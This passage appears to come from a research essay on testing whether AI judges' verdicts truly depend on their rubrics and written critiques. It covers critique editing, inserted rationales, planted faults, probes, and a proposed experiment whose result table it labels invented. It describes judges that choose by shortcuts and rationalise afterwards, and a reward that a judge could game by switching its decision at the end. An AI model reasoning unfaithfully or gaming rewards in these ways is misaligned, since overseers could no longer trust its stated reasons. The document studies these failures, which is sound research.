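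Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers of judges could similarly grade only the finished critique and not any reasoning before it. Training would then put less pressure on the judge to make that reasoning look good, and a mismatch between the reasoning and the critique would be a warning sign.

### What each test predicts

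The table compares a judge whose verdict depends on the intended steps with one that picks a winner by a shortcut, such as length, and justifies the choice afterwards.

| Test | Verdict depends on the steps | Shortcut first, reasons afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | Same winner | Same winner, unless the shortcut is position |
| Reverse the criterion | The verdict reverses | The verdict stays |
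| Delete the criterion that decides the case | The preference weakens | No change |
| Edit the critique | The judge follows the edit or corrects it | The judge ignores the edit |
| Plant one fault in a copy of an answer | The faulty copy loses | About half the faulty copies lose |
| Give an unfamiliar criterion | The verdict follows it | The verdict follows the old preference |
| Leave out the instruction to write a rubric | The judge still checks what the prompt requires | Accuracy barely changes, but the checks may disappear |
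| Probe the model's activations | The verdict emerges as the judge works through the steps | The verdict is there before the critique starts |

Swapping the answers is easy but reveals the least, because it catches only position bias.

Deleting a criterion works as a test only if nothing else conveys the same requirement. In the first rubric for the notice, removing the date item cuts reply B's lead from six points to one. But the user also asked for the date in the prompt, so a good judge may still count a missing date as a serious fault. *PReMISE* (2026) removes the whole rubric to measure how much it improves accuracy, but this doesn't identify which criterion made the difference.

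### Editing the critique

To test whether the verdict depends on the critique, a researcher can stop the judge partway through the critique, replace one of its findings and let it continue. For the notice, the inserted sentence could be "Reply B gives 15 May, which is the wrong day." If the verdict does depend on the critique, the judge should either become more likely to choose A or recheck reply B and correct the inserted error. A judge whose verdict was fixed from the start would choose B without mentioning the error.

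*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts a model's responses to an altered reasoning step into silent bypass, correction and error propagation. Silent bypass is the clearest sign that the written step did not matter, but it differs only slightly from correction. A response counts as correction if the model returns to the right number without comment, and as silent bypass if it reaches the right answer by an unrelated route.

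In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a judge before and after reinforcement learning. The judge compares two possible next actions for an agent, for example in a simulated household, and must pick the one an expert took. Its GRPO training rewards the choice and the format but not the reasoning, much like the training of label-only judges of answers.

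For each of 400 pairs, the team inserted a rationale for the wrong action. The untrained model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%. When the trained model chose without a rationale, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%, a difference of 23 pairs.

Training may have made the choice less dependent on the written reasons, or it may have made the model better at recognising bad reasons, which is what a developer would want. To help tell which happened, the 287 cases in which the trained model resisted could be sorted by whether it silently ignored the bad reasons or corrected them. The result without a rationale suggests that writing one helped somewhat, but that the model could make most of its correct choices without it.

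Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used inserted arguments to test 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, including whether a research paper should be accepted. They count a model's reasoning as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Stance consistency: the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed its mind. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument.
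- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the later reasoning or the answer.

The test includes only cases where the inserted argument opposes the model's original conclusion, since otherwise there would be no change to look for. The models failed 49.7% of the time, mostly through inconsistency. Within model families, adding reinforcement learning after imitation could make the reasoning less faithful even when accuracy did not fall. A reward for correct answers has the same form as a judge's outcome reward, which is a reason to test judges trained only on labels for the same effect.

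The definition counts a model's reasoning as unfaithful even if the model spots the inserted error, explains it and returns to its first conclusion, because this shows no causal influence. Most of the failures came from inconsistency, so such corrections can't explain them, but they would matter for a judge that had learned to check its work.

Dependence can also be part of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation, with the reward

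r = 1(decision correct) · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

Here dep indicates whether the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. A correct final decision earns 1.3 if the two differ and 1 if they match. A judge trained with this reward could learn to favor the wrong reply at first and switch at the end to get the bonus. *Why2Speak* also replaces the reasoning with neutral filler to test whether the decision depends on the content of the reasoning or only on the extra text.

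Tapwal and colleagues try to make the judge's scores depend on its written reasoning by having it first write notes on each answer, with quotations from the source. The judge can't edit these notes afterwards and has to base its scores on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to false labels. However, the judge sees both answers while it takes notes, so an early preference can still influence what it quotes.

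### Planting one fault

A researcher can change one thing in an answer instead of interfering with the judge's reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create training data. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The original and the rewrite form a pair in which the better answer is known.

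Other pairs teach the reward model what to ignore. The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, so they don't need to list the possible shortcuts in advance. For example, neither reply A nor reply B answers a question about cooking pasta, so A's bullet points shouldn't raise its score. Training on both kinds of pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning.

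Their reward model is scalar, but similar pairs could test a generative judge. A judge that relies on length or style would have to guess between reply B and the copy that says 15 May, while one that checks the date would choose the original and say why. A judge that passes can find the fault when nothing else differs, but it might still choose by length when lengths differ, so the test also needs faulty copies that are shorter or better formatted than the original.

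*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a stated reason for a reward model's preference by adding the feature in question to the lower-scoring answer, removing it from the higher-scoring one and checking whether the scores move as predicted. For the notice, adding the date to reply A would raise its rubric score from 4 to 9, and removing the date from reply B would lower its score from 10 to 5. Either edit would shrink B's lead from six points to one, but B would still win. The test therefore has to track scores or probabilities, because the verdict stays the same even though the date affects the scores.

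Each edit has to change only one quality, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's rewrites only approximate this. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) largely avoids the problem in mathematics by changing only a solution's final answer, from right to wrong or the reverse. The date in the notice can be edited as cleanly, but few other criteria outside mathematics can.

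### New criteria and missing instructions

Two test sets measure whether reward models can follow written criteria. RABench, from *RewardAnything* (2025), gives a model a principle and several answers, and checks whether its evaluation adapts to the principle. PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), has 487 samples on which three human annotators agreed, with criteria such as "contains repetitions" or "key information is missing".

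A high score on a test of whether a judge follows its rubric doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught this skill, because the starting model may already have had it. Showing that requires testing the same model before and after training, with criteria that weren't in the training data. Criteria that good answers usually meet, such as avoiding repetition, are also weak tests, because a judge that ignores the rubric and picks the better answer will usually be right. A criterion that goes against the judge's usual preference is more informative. For example, if the rubric asks only for a friendly greeting, a reply that has one should beat a reply that doesn't, even if the friendly reply leaves out a date that the other includes.

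Removing the instruction to write a rubric tests whether a judge follows the steps without being told to. Agent experiments by Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained models only to compare two actions, then tested whether the models could generate actions without being given candidates. Qwen3-8B's completion rate on household tasks in new settings rose from 39.3% before training to 59.5% after, but Olmo-3-7B's rose only from 10.9% to 11.9%.

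Even Qwen's gain may not come from learning to compare options, because training a model to pick the expert's action also teaches it what experts do. In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, the judge began to skip its reasoning once training no longer included a format check. Models may therefore write out their reasoning only as long as a prompt or reward requires it.

### Probing the activations

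A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses probes to measure how well reward models capture six dimensions of preference. *Why2Speak* uses them to find the point in a model's reasoning where its decision becomes readable.

If a probe could predict that a judge would choose reply B before the judge wrote anything, the critique might not affect the choice. The choice could still have the right basis, because the judge may have detected the missing date while processing the replies. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

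Running the probe under two opposite rubrics would help show whether the judge uses the rubric. If the early verdict changes with the rubric, the judge has used the rubric, even if it did so before writing the critique. If the early verdict stays the same, the judge is more likely following a fixed preference.

### A test with 500 pairs

None of these studies compares a judge trained only on preference labels with one rewarded for its critiques to see whether their verdicts depend on the rubric. A test could do this with 500 response pairs, each judged under two rubrics that call for opposite verdicts.

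For example, a judge could compare two accurate summaries of the landlord's notice, a single sentence with the date and hours and a 55-word version that covers every instruction. The short summary wins under the rubric "fits on one line of a noticeboard", and the long one wins under "tells tenants everything they need to do". People would check each pair under both rubrics and discard any they disagreed on. Since the judge has to pick a winner each time, it can't answer "not met" twice. A judge that ignores the rubric picks the same summary under both, so it is right exactly half the time.

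The three judges would start from the same model. One gets no training, one learns from labels alone, and one also earns a reward for its critiques, on the same pairs and for the same number of steps. Each judges every pair once with each rubric and a second time with the first rubric. The order of the summaries stays the same within a pair, so that only the rubric changes. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

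| Judge | Verdict changes with the rubric | Verdict changes on a repeat run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52% | 20% | 32 |
| Label only | 38% | 8% | 30 |
| Critique-rewarded | 62% | 8% | 54 |

The repeat runs show that the judge responds to rubrics about equally with and without label-only training. The first column alone suggests that training made it less responsive, but that difference is mainly because the untrained judge was less stable. The researchers should also check whether verdicts changed in the right direction, since a judge that picks the wrong summary under both rubrics has also changed its verdict.

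The standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p) / 500), or about 2.2 points when p is near 50%. For the differences in the last column, it is between 2.5 and 3 points if the runs are independent. The 2-point difference between the untrained and label-only judges could therefore easily be chance, but the 24-point difference between the label-only and critique-rewarded judges is far larger than chance would produce.

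If the critique-rewarded judge wrote much better critiques but responded to the rubric no more than the label-only judge, the critique reward would have improved the writing without making the verdict depend more on the rubric. If the label-only judge did worse than the untrained judge while its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose, it would probably have learned shortcuts.

This design tests whether the verdict depends on the rubric, but a judge could use the rubric without relying on its own critique. To test whether the verdict depends on the critique, the researchers could keep the noticeboard rubric in the prompt and insert the critique that the judge wrote for the other rubric. As a control, they would insert a second critique written for the noticeboard rubric. If the verdict depends on the critique, the judge should choose the long summary more often with the mismatched critique than with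 the control, unless it notices the mismatch and says so.

To test transfer, the researchers could use kinds of criteria absent from the training data in half of the pairs, which raises the standard error for each half to about three points. They could also remove the rubric and put the requirement in the user's request, for example "This has to fit on one line," so that the judge has to find the criterion itself.

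Training is a final source of error, because two runs with the same data can produce different judges. With only one run per version, a five-point gap could come from chance differences in training, however many pairs the test contained. Training each of the two trained versions three times would give seven judges, including the untrained one, and 10,500 judgments in the main test. These would take about 28 hours on two H100 processors, at the 9.5 seconds per pair that Jiao and colleagues measured for their 8-billion-parameter judge.
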